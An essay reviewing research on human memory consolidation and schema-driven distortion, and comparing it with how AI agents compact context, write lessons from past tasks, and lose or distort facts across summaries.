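Rate-distortion theory assumes that a memory already has a model of what is typical. People have to build that model from their own experiences, and they seem to build part of it afterwards, as the brain reorganizes stored episodes over days, months or years, a process called systems consolidation. If detail has to be lost before general knowledge can form, the loss should happen during this process.

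### Two learning systems

People with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones. The usual explanation is that the hippocampus records an event first and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gradually takes over. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain would need both. A network that learns general patterns uses the same connections for many facts, so learning one new fact quickly can damage the others. They trained a simulated network on birds and fish, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin with familiar animals, the network learned more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores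 an event at once and later replays it among other memories, so that the neocortex can learn slowly enough to preserve what it already knows.

This explains where a memory goes but not whether it changes on the way. The early consolidation view assumed that it stayed faithful to the event, according to *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*. Yet Bartlett's volunteers had already produced shorter and more stereotyped versions of a folk tale each time they retold it. Gordon Winocur and Morris Moscovitch argue that the memory is transformed. In their account, the neocortex acquires a version with little more than the gist, while vivid detail still depends on the hippocampus. The two versions can coexist, so forming the gist doesn't by itself destroy the detail.

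Schemas can also alter a memory well before slow consolidation could have had much effect. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) describes an experiment by Raykov and colleagues in which participants watched videos that ended where the event naturally ended, stopped before that point, or ran on past it. For each kind of video, 56 people recalled what they had seen after a short delay and 84 after a long one. Raykov and colleagues counted extension errors, in which people added an ending they hadn't seen, and omission errors, in which they left out something they had seen. At both delays, people often completed the videos that stopped early and shortened the ones that ran on.

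Memories also seem to become more general over time. Spens and Burgess analysed 2,779 written accounts of personal events and 1,319 retellings from months later. A language model rated the retellings as less concrete, less detailed and less specific.

### A network that learns from replay

In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) turned this theory into a working simulation. One network represents the hippocampus. It stores 10,000 pictures of simple coloured objects after one exposure to each, and when it receives part of a picture, it returns the closest stored one. When it receives random noise, it also returns a stored picture, which is how the simulation imitates replay during rest.

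The replayed pictures then train a second network, which represents the neocortex. Like the networks that Nagy, Török and Orbán used to imitate forgetting, it learns to rebuild each picture from a short code, here 20 numbers called latent variables. Training also keeps these numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so new combinations produce plausible pictures. To test recall, Spens and Burgess blanked out a tenth of a picture's values. The second network inferred the latent variables from the remaining values and rebuilt the whole picture.

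Nobody told this network what shapes or colours were, but it had to represent them to rebuild the pictures. As training went on, a simple classifier could read the object's shape from the latent variables more and more accurately. The network could also solve visual analogies by arithmetic on those variables:

new picture = A + (B − C)

If B shows a sphere and C shows a similar scene with a cylinder, B minus C represents the change from cylinder to sphere. Adding that difference to A, another scene with a cylinder, produces A's scene with a sphere instead. The network can therefore construct events that never happened, much as Schacter thinks people do when they imagine the future.

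The same network distorts what it recalls. Spens and Burgess trained a version of it on handwritten digits, and the digits it rebuilt looked more like other examples of the same digit than the originals had. The network also shifted unusually close or distant views of a scene towards the usual distance. People seem to do the same, though psychologists dispute the details.

Both effects occur because the network describes each picture with only 20 numbers. Those numbers capture common differences between pictures, so none of them represents an odd stroke in a single digit. The network draws what usually appears there instead, which repairs damage to a typical picture but makes its copy of an undamaged, unusual picture less accurate.

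In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampal network also stores any part of the picture that the other network predicted badly. At recall, the system generates the typical picture, then replaces the badly predicted parts with the stored ones. When Spens and Burgess required a larger prediction error before the system stored a detail, memories took up less space, but recall became more typical and less accurate. This version also made the DRM error, more often with longer lists, as people do.

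A person may not notice when general knowledge fills a gap in memory. *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who looks at a water mill and ignores the creek beside it. She later remembers a mill with a creek that may look quite different from the real one. In the paper's simulation, each image showed a digit against a background, and the system stored only part of the image. When it recalled the wrong background, it was more likely to produce one that usually went with that digit than an unrelated one.

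In the 2024 simulations, the system gained general knowledge without losing the original events. Spens and Burgess didn't model forgetting in the first network, so all 10,000 pictures stayed there while the second network learned from them. The second network had to leave detail out of its 20 numbers, but keeping the complete record didn't harm its learning, and discarding the originals would only have saved storage. The distortions appeared when the system relied on the second network alone.

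### When should consolidation stop?

Spens and Burgess suppose that replay continues until the neocortex can reproduce even details it once could not predict, after which the brain no longer needs the hippocampal record. Weinan Sun, Madhu Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that replay can continue for too long.

Their model has a "teacher" that generates experiences, a "notebook" (the hippocampus) that records them, and a "student" (the neocortex) that learns from the notebook by replay. When the experiences are partly unpredictable, more replay always helps the student reproduce what is in the notebook, but past a certain point its predictions about new experiences get worse because it starts to learn chance details as if they were general patterns. The woman who timed her walks overfitted in the same way, but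 here the overfitting comes from copying memories too thoroughly into general knowledge.

A small calculation shows how the best stopping point depends on chance. Suppose someone expects any café to serve her in 10 minutes, and her first visit to a new one takes 16. Cafés differ in their usual waiting time, with variance *S*, and visits to the same café differ by luck, with variance *N*. If she moves her expectation a fraction *f* of the way from 10 to 16, the average squared error in her estimate of a café's usual time, over many cafés, is

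(1 − *f*)² × *S* + *f*² × *N*

This is smallest when *f* = *S* / (*S* + *N*). If the two variances are equal, she should go halfway and expect 13 minutes next time. Going all the way to 16 would make her estimates no better, on average, than if she ignored the visit. If the variance from luck is three times the variance between cafés, she should expect 11.5 minutes, and going all the way would triple the error she'd have if she ignored the visit.

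She can still remember that the visit took 16 minutes, just as the walker could keep her notes. Sun and colleagues likewise propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalization, and leaves the rest in the hippocampus. They suggest this is why some memories always depend on the hippocampus.

The proposal describes what a well-designed brain would do. A real brain would have to estimate how predictable its experiences are, which is hard to judge from a single event. Still, the proposal limits any defence of abstraction, because turning episodes into general knowledge helps only to the extent that the episodes contain something general. An agent that sees one download fail and concludes that the server is unreliable may be worse off than one that draws no conclusion.

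### False recognition in artificial memory

Two papers from 2026 claim that some memory errors occur in any memory organized by meaning, even without a brain or consolidation. The same group wrote both papers, and its members declare financial interests in the company Dynamis Labs.

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to words so that related words get similar lists. Many AI systems use embeddings to search their stored notes. The researchers took 24 DRM word lists and counted a word as remembered if its similarity score was above 0.82, a cut-off they chose because it excluded all unrelated words. The system accepted 14 of the 24 theme words missing from the lists (58.3 per cent).

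They compare this with a human rate of about 55 per cent, but the human rate depends a good deal on the test. In the first experiment in *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), people recalled the words unaided, and the rate was 40 per cent. Recognition tests have given rates of around 80 per cent. The computer's task was closer to recognition, so the near match with 55 per cent doesn't show much.

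The second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compared several kinds of memory. Search by embeddings again accepted 58.3 per cent of the missing words, and a system that links related memories in a graph accepted 20.8 per cent. Keyword search accepted none, but it agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5 per cent of queries. With the list in its context, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model by current standards, also accepted none. It only had to answer whether a given word was in the list.

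The paper argues that the error can't be separated from semantic organization, and offers a proof for systems that give each word a score and accept everything above a cut-off. The score is in effect a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's embedding. If the missing word's embedding is an average of the embeddings of the words on the list, its score is the average of their scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any cut-off low enough to accept all the studied words must therefore accept the missing one too.

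This is strictly true only if the missing word is an exact average. If it is only close to an average, it may score slightly below every studied word, and a cut-off in that gap could separate it from them. The researchers report that all 24 missing words were close enough for the proof to apply at the cut-off they used, but this result doesn't rule out a better cut-off.

The proof also leaves out the obvious test of comparing the word in question with each stored word separately. A studied word then matches itself perfectly. For four of the lists, *The Geometry of Forgetting* gives similarity scores of 1.000 for studied words and between 0.819 and 0.835 for the missing ones. A cut-off of 0.9 would have separated the two groups without error on those lists, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the groups as "geometrically indistinguishable". A cut-off that strict would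 be useless for finding related memories, but a system could search with a loose one and then use a strict one to decide whether a word had been studied.

Ray Barman and colleagues accept that an exact record or a separate check can prevent the error, and their proof excludes systems that have either. They call the language model's list-checking a workaround with its own drawback. In another of their tests, the same model retrieved facts almost perfectly with up to about 100 similar ones in its context, but almost always failed with 200 or more. Stronger models may do better. But a model that can process the words' meanings and still read the list is good evidence that a memory can hold both meaning and an exact record. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found that even small models could repeat lists of up to 50 digits almost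 perfectly.

If similarity of meaning is the only evidence for whether something appeared, a memory system will tend to accept things that fit. Compaction can put an agent in this position by removing the text it would have checked. If the summary says "the user supplied a list of words about tiredness and night-time", the agent can only guess whether "sleep" was among them, and it will probably guess yes because the word fits the description.

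Compressing by similarity doesn't reliably produce useful general knowledge either. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman and colleagues merged similar memories of images into averages. This shrank the store by 62.5 per cent, but the system's loss of performance on earlier categories rose from 0.10 to 0.39 on their scale, because averaging had blurred the differences between neighbouring categories.

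### The usual step in place of the unusual one

In their 2026 model, Spens and Burgess use a language model to represent the neocortex, which makes the simulation much more like an agent's summary. The system stores a short story as a compressed code for its gist, and can add the phrases that the language model predicts least well from that code. The language model later rebuilds the story.

In one story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. The version rebuilt from the gist alone has her oversleep and then get lost looking for the office. Another story breaks off mid-sentence while a guitarist, Jake, is auditioning for a band. In the rebuilt version, the band accepts him. The model tended to complete the 100 stories that broke off early and trim the 100 that ran on too long, as the people in Raykov's experiment did.

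Spens and Burgess then trained the language model on its own reconstructions, and the stories drifted further. They call the result an "approximation of an approximation", a phrase that also describes an agent's history after a second compaction.

A compactor that did the same to a work session could produce a summary that looks ordinary but is wrong. Suppose an agent finds that a website breaks unless it restarts the server before clearing the cache, the reverse of the usual order. The compactor writes that the agent "cleared the cache and restarted the server". Both steps happened, but an agent that follows this order next time will break the site again. Or compaction might begin while a program is still installing, and the compactor might record it as installed. The next compactor would receive only a plausible sentence, with no sign that part of it was a guess.

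The simulations used short stories, so they don't show how often this happens in real sessions. They do suggest a remedy, which is to write the summary, find the passages a model would have trouble predicting from it, and keep those word for word. Spens and Burgess found that adding a few surprising phrases to the gist made recall more accurate while using much less space than the full story. Doing this might well preserve the reversed order of the two steps.

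Surprise is a poor guide to importance, though. A random session number is almost impossible to predict but may be useless an hour later. Users often say things like "Ask me before deleting anything", so a compactor that kept only surprising text could easily leave that instruction out.

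## Do agents do better with lessons than with records?

After finishing a task, an agent can save the trajectory to consult later or write down a lesson, such as "on this website, filter the orders by date before opening any". Writing lessons is the closest thing agents have to human memory consolidation, and most of the evidence that abstraction helps agents with new cases comes from agents that do this.

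It is a different job from compaction, though. Colaco and Lahjouji distinguish trimming the working context within a task from consolidating memory between tasks. After a compaction, the inbox agent is still working on the same mailbox, so losing the list of emails it has opened would harm it. When it starts on another user's mailbox, dropping that list would help, because the list is useless there and might even mislead it. A rule for recognizing newsletters, however, could save it a lot of work.

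### From trajectory to lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a typical method. When an agent finishes a task, a language model reads the trajectory and, without seeing the right answer, judges whether the agent succeeded. A model then extracts several lessons, taking strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For the next task, the system uses embeddings to find lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank only adds lessons to its store, while other systems also merge, rewrite or delete them.

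Lessons take several forms. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) separates reflections, which give advice, from facts, which record what the agent observed. In its example of a reflection, compiling a C program failed because libraries were missing, so the agent should try Python instead. The matching fact would be only that the libraries were missing, which remains true even if the advice is bad. Lessons can also be workflows, which are series of steps with the particulars left blank, or skills, which are usually code the agent can run again.

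Researchers tried most of these forms early on. Generative Agents (2023) gave simulated people a stream of remembered episodes, Reflexion (2023) had agents write notes on their failures, and Voyager (2023) built a library of skills. ExpeL (2024) distilled lessons from an agent's past tasks. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes reflecting on one trajectory from abstracting across many, where an agent can compare successes with failures to work out when a rule stops applying.

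### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, had GPT-4 extract workflows from tasks that a model judged it had solved. For example, it would extract the smaller routine of searching for a product from an order for dry cat food on Amazon, leaving the product's name blank. The agent could also build new workflows from earlier ones. It added steps to a workflow for finding a place on a map by name to make one for finding the place's zip code.

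On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, this agent solved 35.5 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for the best earlier agent that used no human-written knowledge of the sites. Many WebArena tasks share a template with others, so an agent can do well by reusing a solution. To rule this out, Wang, Mao and colleagues tested the agent on one task from each template. It still solved 33.2 per cent, while a version of the earlier agent that saw pages in the same format solved 20.5 per cent.

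Their results on Mind2Web, which scores individual steps on a wide range of websites, are harder to interpret. On unfamiliar kinds of site, workflows raised the share of correct steps from 18.6 to 35.5 per cent. But an agent with workflows picked at random from the training sites reached 32.6 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on having lessons that suited the task. The workflows may have helped just by showing what a sensible series of actions looks like. Even with workflows, the agent got every step right in only 1.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent without them.

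ReasoningBank raised overall success on WebArena by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points with three models, all of which are now well behind the best. When the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing lessons, success rose by another 2.4 to 3.0 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent.

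WebArena's hardest test of transfer is a group of 29 tasks that each involve several websites. With ReasoningBank, each model solved only one or two more of these than without memory. Lessons seem to help with new tasks of a familiar kind, but there is little evidence that they help with less familiar kinds.

### Lessons against the records behind them

These gains don't show that abstraction itself helps, because the comparison is with an agent without memory, which lacks both the experience and the lessons drawn from it. A better test compares an agent given the lessons with one given the records they came from.

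Wang, Mao and colleagues made a similar comparison. They tested workflows written by a model against those produced by a simple rule, which kept whole series of actions and removed only duplicates and steps that couldn't work. On WebArena, the agent solved 35.6 per cent of tasks with the rule and 35.5 per cent with the model's more abstract workflows. On Mind2Web, the model's workflows did slightly better, with 45.1 per cent of steps correct compared with 43.4 per cent for the rule. Most of the benefit apparently came from having past examples in any form.

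Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for lessons. On WebArena, ReasoningBank beat Synapse, which stores past trajectories, by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Synapse normally keeps only successes, so some of this lead came from ReasoningBank's use of failures. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank's lead fell from 9.1 points to 5.9 when, like Synapse, it learned only from successes.

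Adding failed attempts to Synapse's store raised its score by only about one point. A record of a failed attempt shows the mistake without explaining it, so an agent may not know what to avoid. A lesson can explain the mistake, which is a plausible benefit of abstraction. But lessons are also much shorter than trajectories, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of abstraction from the effect of length.

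*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result for lessons. Its method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or did harm. One copy of a model attempts tasks, a second draws insights from the attempts, and a third turns these into small additions, which ordinary code merges into the playbook.

An agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and no memory scored an average of 42.4 per cent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email. It averaged 46.0 per cent with as many worked examples as its context window could hold, and 59.4 per cent with an ACE playbook. ACE still reached 57.2 per cent without the right answers to learn from, because the agent could see whether its code ran.

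Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, got a less favourable result with newer models. They gave agents either a full set of stored trajectories or lessons that ACE, Agent Workflow Memory or Dynamic Cheatsheet wrote from the same set. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed on AppWorld and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

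| Test and model | No memory | Stored trajectories | Best lesson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 Mini | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini | 52 | 59 | 57 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 90 | 85 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 Mini | 52 | 81 | 60 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 |

The last column takes the best of several methods in each row, which favours lessons, yet the trajectories still won in five of the seven rows. But the AppWorld results are close, and the paper labels its trajectory logs as "summarized", so they may not have been complete records. The experiment also held the source material constant but did not control the amount of text the agent read.

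*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) better isolates the effect of the memory's form. For each new task, the agent gets one past trajectory, either whole or adapted to the task, with the same model and the same budget of tool calls. The adapted version raised success to 62.3 per cent and used 48.9 per cent fewer tokens. According to the paper, a full trajectory mixes a useful procedure with details that no longer apply, and a general summary written without the new task in view doesn't fix this.

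In this experiment, leaving material out seems to have improved the agent's work as well as its efficiency, as the strongest claim about useful loss requires. But the system kept the full trajectory and shortened it only once the new task was known, which a compactor usually can't do.

(There are also less drastic ways to shorten a record. *LIMBO* (2026) tests trimmed trajectories that cut long tool outputs but keep every command, because compression that drops individual tokens can break the exact format that tools expect.)

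### Rewriting a memory until it fails

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites the agent's memory after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tracked one such memory on the AppWorld benchmark. By step 60 it had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. The old memory would have fitted easily in a modern context window, so lack of room doesn't explain the rewrite.

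ACE avoids this kind of sudden loss because no model rewrites the whole playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also argue that people often benefit from concise generalizations, while language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters themselves. They acknowledge that some tasks need only a short rule.

Small edits don't prevent every decline, however. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE for 400 updates on AppWorld, its score ended 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4 Mini and 10 points below it with Claude Sonnet 5.

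The researchers studied the decline most closely on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these without memory. The researchers then gave it correct solutions to the same puzzles and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, but it solved 18 when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once.

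The drop from 19 to 10 probably overstates the harm, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model happened to solve, and it would miss some of them on another try. In ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 70.0 per cent with lessons written all at once and 55.8 per cent with lessons updated one puzzle at a time. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, accuracy fell from 55.1 per cent after the first round of updates to 38.5 per cent after the tenth, a decline that the choice of puzzles can't explain.

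To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory, and tested the model on new puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory, the model solved 38.6 per cent of them.

| How the model updates its memory | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but rewrites none | 64.0 |
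| Only adds lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the solutions themselves, as code | 76.6 |

Rewriting lessons did the damage, not removing text, since deleting lessons helped. Letting old lessons influence new ones also did harm, but only when the model updated after every puzzle. When it updated after every eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons made its results slightly worse.

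Records that described the solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4, no better than the best lessons. The remaining gap to 76.6 may therefore come from losing the exact code rather than from abstraction itself.

The length of the memory doesn't seem to matter much either. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only from 44.2 to 42.0 per cent, which could be chance. This is some evidence that old material doesn't distract a strong model, though separate puzzles are probably easier to ignore than an agent's own abandoned plans.

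Stronger models have the same problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four models manage their own memories in OpenCode, a coding agent, and tested them on 50 puzzles as those memories were updated. GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent without memory, 80 at its best and 68 after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40 without memory to 58, then fell to 48, which was still better than having no memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28 to 40 but ended at 18, worse than with no memory. Taking the best of several scores exaggerates any later fall, but it doesn't explain why two of the four models ended up doing worse than they had without memory.

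### Wrong lessons, and lessons that are too broad

An agent that retrieves a record of a similar task tends to do something similar. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this "experience following" and finds that it spreads errors from stored records to later tasks. The paper proposes deleting redundant records that agents have rarely retrieved lately and records that have led to poor results.

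An agent may relearn a bad lesson after it has been deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty rule, stores the result, and later derives the same rule from it. Suppose the inbox agent wrongly concludes that users don't need receipts more than a year old. It suggests deleting some, and the user agrees without looking closely. The agent now has a record of an apparently successful task and can learn the rule again from that record.

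To fix this, they store only trajectories and outcomes, and write new guidance from them for each new task. Across their tests, this design had the highest overall success on unseen tasks and the lowest average cost in model calls of the memory designs they compared.

Good feedback also limits the damage. An agent gets an error when its code crashes, but no such signal when it mislabels a term in a financial report. On a test of such labelling, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 per cent without memory and 67.3 per cent when ACE learned from the model's answers during the test, without the correct ones to check them against.

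ReasoningBank seems to work despite a fair number of mistakes in judging which attempts succeeded. The model that judged them was right only 72.7 per cent of the time on shopping tasks, and agents had similar success with simulated judges that were between 70 and 90 per cent accurate. Perhaps many lessons are sensible advice whether or not the attempt behind them succeeded.

A lesson can also be wrong for tasks other than the one it came from. In ALFWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that lessons about putting an object somewhere misled agents when the task required cleaning the object first. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* says an agent can safely treat two situations as the same only if one action is good enough in both, which isn't true here. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, deleting one workflow raised the success rate, because that workflow had kept leading the agent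 to the next page of results when it should have bought something.

A similar problem occurs in robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent's notes record when to call a program that controls the robot and how many steps to run it for, but the same instructions can work in one scene and fail in another.

Some lessons can become too specific while others become too vague. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, one early memory contained the advice to use the stove for boiling tasks, or a lighter if the stove was broken. The average test score was 7.45 with this memory and −7.68 after ten rounds of consolidation. By then the memory included an incidental detail from one episode, that the bathroom could be the right place to leave a substance after measuring it in the living room. Other lessons from these tests were too vague to use, such as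 the lesson that mixing "the correct ingredients" may be necessary to make a mixture.

When the researchers gave an agent puzzles from only one family, its lessons overfitted. The agent still solved exact repeats but did badly on simple variations. A test that only repeated earlier tasks would not have revealed the problem.

### Back to a task in progress

A compactor can't follow the same steps as these systems because it works before the task is over. Nobody can yet judge whether the agent succeeded, so a summary may describe an approach as sound when it will later fail. The agent also has to pick up exactly where it left off. ReasoningBank's lessons leave out low-level details on purpose, but an agent halfway through a repair needs to know which file it has changed and which test still fails.

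The gains from lessons therefore can't count as gains from compaction. The damage from rewriting is more likely to apply to compaction, since a compactor also works from its own earlier text. GPT-5.4 did better when it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once than when it kept revising them, and a compactor can similarly summarize either the whole transcript or its last summary. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied lessons about how to solve problems, which they distinguish from compressing a context window. Someone would have to test both kinds of summary on long tasks to find out whether the difference justifies going back to the transcript.

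## Which of Schacter's seven errors do compacting agents make?

Compacting agents make errors that roughly match each of Schacter's seven "sins" of memory. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own summary can lose facts or carry a mistake from one summary to the next, and people make both kinds of error too. But similar errors can have quite different causes, and where they do, Schacter's defence of the human error gives little reason to defend the agent's.

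The table pairs each error with the useful process that Schacter thinks produces it. The explanations for the three kinds of forgetting come from his 1999 article. The rest come from his 2013 article, which covers suggestibility and bias only indirectly, through memory updating and schemas.

| Error in people | By-product of | Nearest failure in a compacting agent | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
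| Transience: forgetting over time | Letting go of information that people no longer need | Exact values and facts drop out of successive summaries | Direct tests |
| Absent-mindedness: lapses of attention | Not recording every event in detail | The summary omits a standing instruction | Direct tests |
| Blocking: failing to retrieve something still in memory | Inhibition, which stops competing memories from all coming to mind at once | A search of stored notes misses the right one | Tests of search, but not after compaction |
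| Misattribution: giving a memory the wrong source | Keeping the gist of events and recombining parts of them | The summary credits a finding to the wrong file, or adds a typical step that never happened | Simulations with short stories |
| Suggestibility: forming memories from other people's suggestions | Updating memories with new information | The summary restates someone's claim as a fact | Indirect |
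| Bias: recalling the past in line with present beliefs | Organizing experience with schemas | The summary makes earlier work fit the latest conclusion | Some summaries present open questions as settled |
| Persistence: being unable to stop recalling something | Forming vivid, lasting memories of danger | A false goal or belief stays in summary after summary | An account of an agent playing one game |

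### Losing exact facts

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how well exact facts survive compaction. They invented 2,000 facts about drugs, each giving a number, such as 47.3, for how strongly a compound binds to a target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly when it had the whole list in its context. The researchers then had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and asked about 20 of the facts. It gave the right number for eight, said it didn't have the information for the other twelve, and never gave a wrong number.

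That 40 per cent rate is hard to believe. A summary that kept 40 per cent of the facts would have to fit 800 facts into fewer than four characters each, which isn't enough for "47.3", let alone the name of the compound. When Zahn and Chana ran a similar test with summaries between a fifth and a twentieth of the original length, the same model answered no questions correctly. Claude Opus, the best of the four models they compared, got 80 per cent right from a summary half as long as the original and 15 per cent from one a tenth as long. Tests like this mostly confirm that a short text can't hold hundreds of unrelated numbers.

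Their second experiment is closer to an agent's work. A conversation of 88 turns included 20 decisions about a software project, each mentioned once. One was to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. On average over five runs, 91 per cent of the decisions were still correct after one summary, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. Each round also compressed the conversation further, to about a thirtieth of its original length by the third, so the losses could come from repeated summarizing, from having less space, or from both. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors speed up with each compaction, but the successive losses of 9, 29 and 16 points don't settle whether they do.

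People forget gradually, and they keep a memory longer if they keep recalling it. Zahn and Chana's results don't suggest that an agent's facts fade this way. Sonnet 4.5 could still find almost any fact when its context window was nearly full. A number from the first minute of a session can remain available for hours and then disappear in a single compaction. A hint can help a person recall something that seemed forgotten, but it can't help an agent recover a number that the summary left out.

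Recent material seems to survive better in agents, as it does in people. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that when a language model wrote the summary, it kept a user's instructions more often if they came late in the history. The paper attributes this to late instructions being closer to the request for a summary, not to older ones having weakened.

After losing a fact, an agent can behave in a way that looks more like bias. Zahn and Chana report that the model went back to ordinary values, such as three retries, and carried on confidently. In the drug test, the model had admitted ignorance when asked for a particular number, but no one asks an agent in the middle of a task whether it still knows the retry limit.

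### Information the agent has but can't find

A person with a word on the tip of her tongue still has the word in memory. According to Schacter, people recover roughly half of such words within about a minute. Often a similar but wrong word keeps coming to mind, and psychologists call these words "ugly sisters", after the ones in Cinderella.

An agent can have the same trouble when it searches stored notes for something its summary left out. Zahn and Chana tested search by embeddings on 40 documents in ten groups of near-copies. Several documents in a group might report trials of the same drug on the same protein, but with different years and results. The search put the right document first only 20 per cent of the time, no better than a random pick from the group. An agent using this kind of search had made no mistakes even with 10,000 ordinary drug facts, so the near-copies must have caused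 the trouble.

Blocking is the closest match on Schacter's list, because in both human memory and an agent's search, similar items get in the way of the right one. His by-product argument fits too. He suggests that without inhibition, everything relevant to a cue would come to mind at once and cause confusion. A search system returns only a few results (five, in Zahn and Chana's tests), which keeps the context short but can leave out the one the agent needs. Still, a better search can avoid these errors without returning more results. When the system also matched exact terms from the question, it found the right document every time.

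Zahn and Chana saw a different retrieval failure in Titans, a neural network that stores facts by adjusting its own connections. It learned up to 50 facts perfectly but could produce at most 40 per cent of them on request. It scored between 45 and 85 per cent on multiple-choice questions, though guessing would account for some of that. People, too, can often recognize a word they can't produce. But Titans doesn't write summaries, so the result is only weak evidence about compaction.

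A blocked person usually knows that something is missing, but an agent whose search returns the wrong document gets no such warning, and one that doesn't know it has lost anything may not search at all. Its summary might even discourage it from looking. In one experiment that Schacter describes, researchers repeatedly questioned people about some of the college sweatshirts in pictures of a crime scene. They later recalled fewer of the other sweatshirts than of other kinds of objects that nobody had asked about. An agent whose summary names three of the five files it changed might similarly overlook the other two, though probably because it takes the list to be complete.

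### Other people's claims

Suppose an agent reads a forum post saying that a software library is no longer maintained, and the compactor writes "the library is no longer maintained". The agent can't tell from its summary that the claim came from a stranger and that the agent never checked it.

This resembles suggestibility but has a different cause. In misinformation experiments, people mix later information into their memory of an event, whereas the compactor has only dropped the source. A closer parallel is an experiment in which people read a list of names that included the obscure "Sebastian Weisdorf". They hardly ever mistook such names for famous ones when tested immediately, but a day later they often did, because the names seemed familiar and they had forgotten why. Schacter classes their mistake as misattribution.

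Researchers don't yet seem to have measured how often summaries restate claims as facts. The nearest evidence comes from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents rely too heavily on their stored memories. In one case, an agent acknowledged that an attribution to Einstein might be wrong but still presented him as the main candidate. So an agent might still rely too heavily on a doubtful claim even if the summary recorded the doubt.

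Recording the source would still be an improvement, and a phrase like "a forum post says" takes only a few tokens. Knowledge Objects, the storage system that Zahn and Chana propose, attaches a source to every fact. An agent has to learn from what it reads, just as people have to update their memories, but it can do so without losing track of who said what. On the evidence so far, the missing source looks like simply a defect.

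### Mistakes that stay in the summary

Gemini 2.5 Pro's long search for tea in *Pokémon* shows how a false belief can keep affecting what an agent does. Breunig quotes Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which describes how false information about the game got into many parts of the agent's context, including its goals and summary, and could "take a very long time to undo". The agent could then become fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals.

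Such a mistake lasts because the model rereads the goals at every call and bases each new summary on the last one. The same process keeps an agent on the right task for hours, so the error is a by-product in Schacter's sense. The agent could avoid it by checking its goals against the game from time to time.

Mistakes can also persist without compaction. Breunig describes an experiment in which researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave models a task in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Scores fell by 39 per cent on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models tended to guess at a solution too early and then rely on the guess, which was still in the conversation. A summary might have helped them if it left out the guess, but would probably have made things worse if it recorded the guess as settled.

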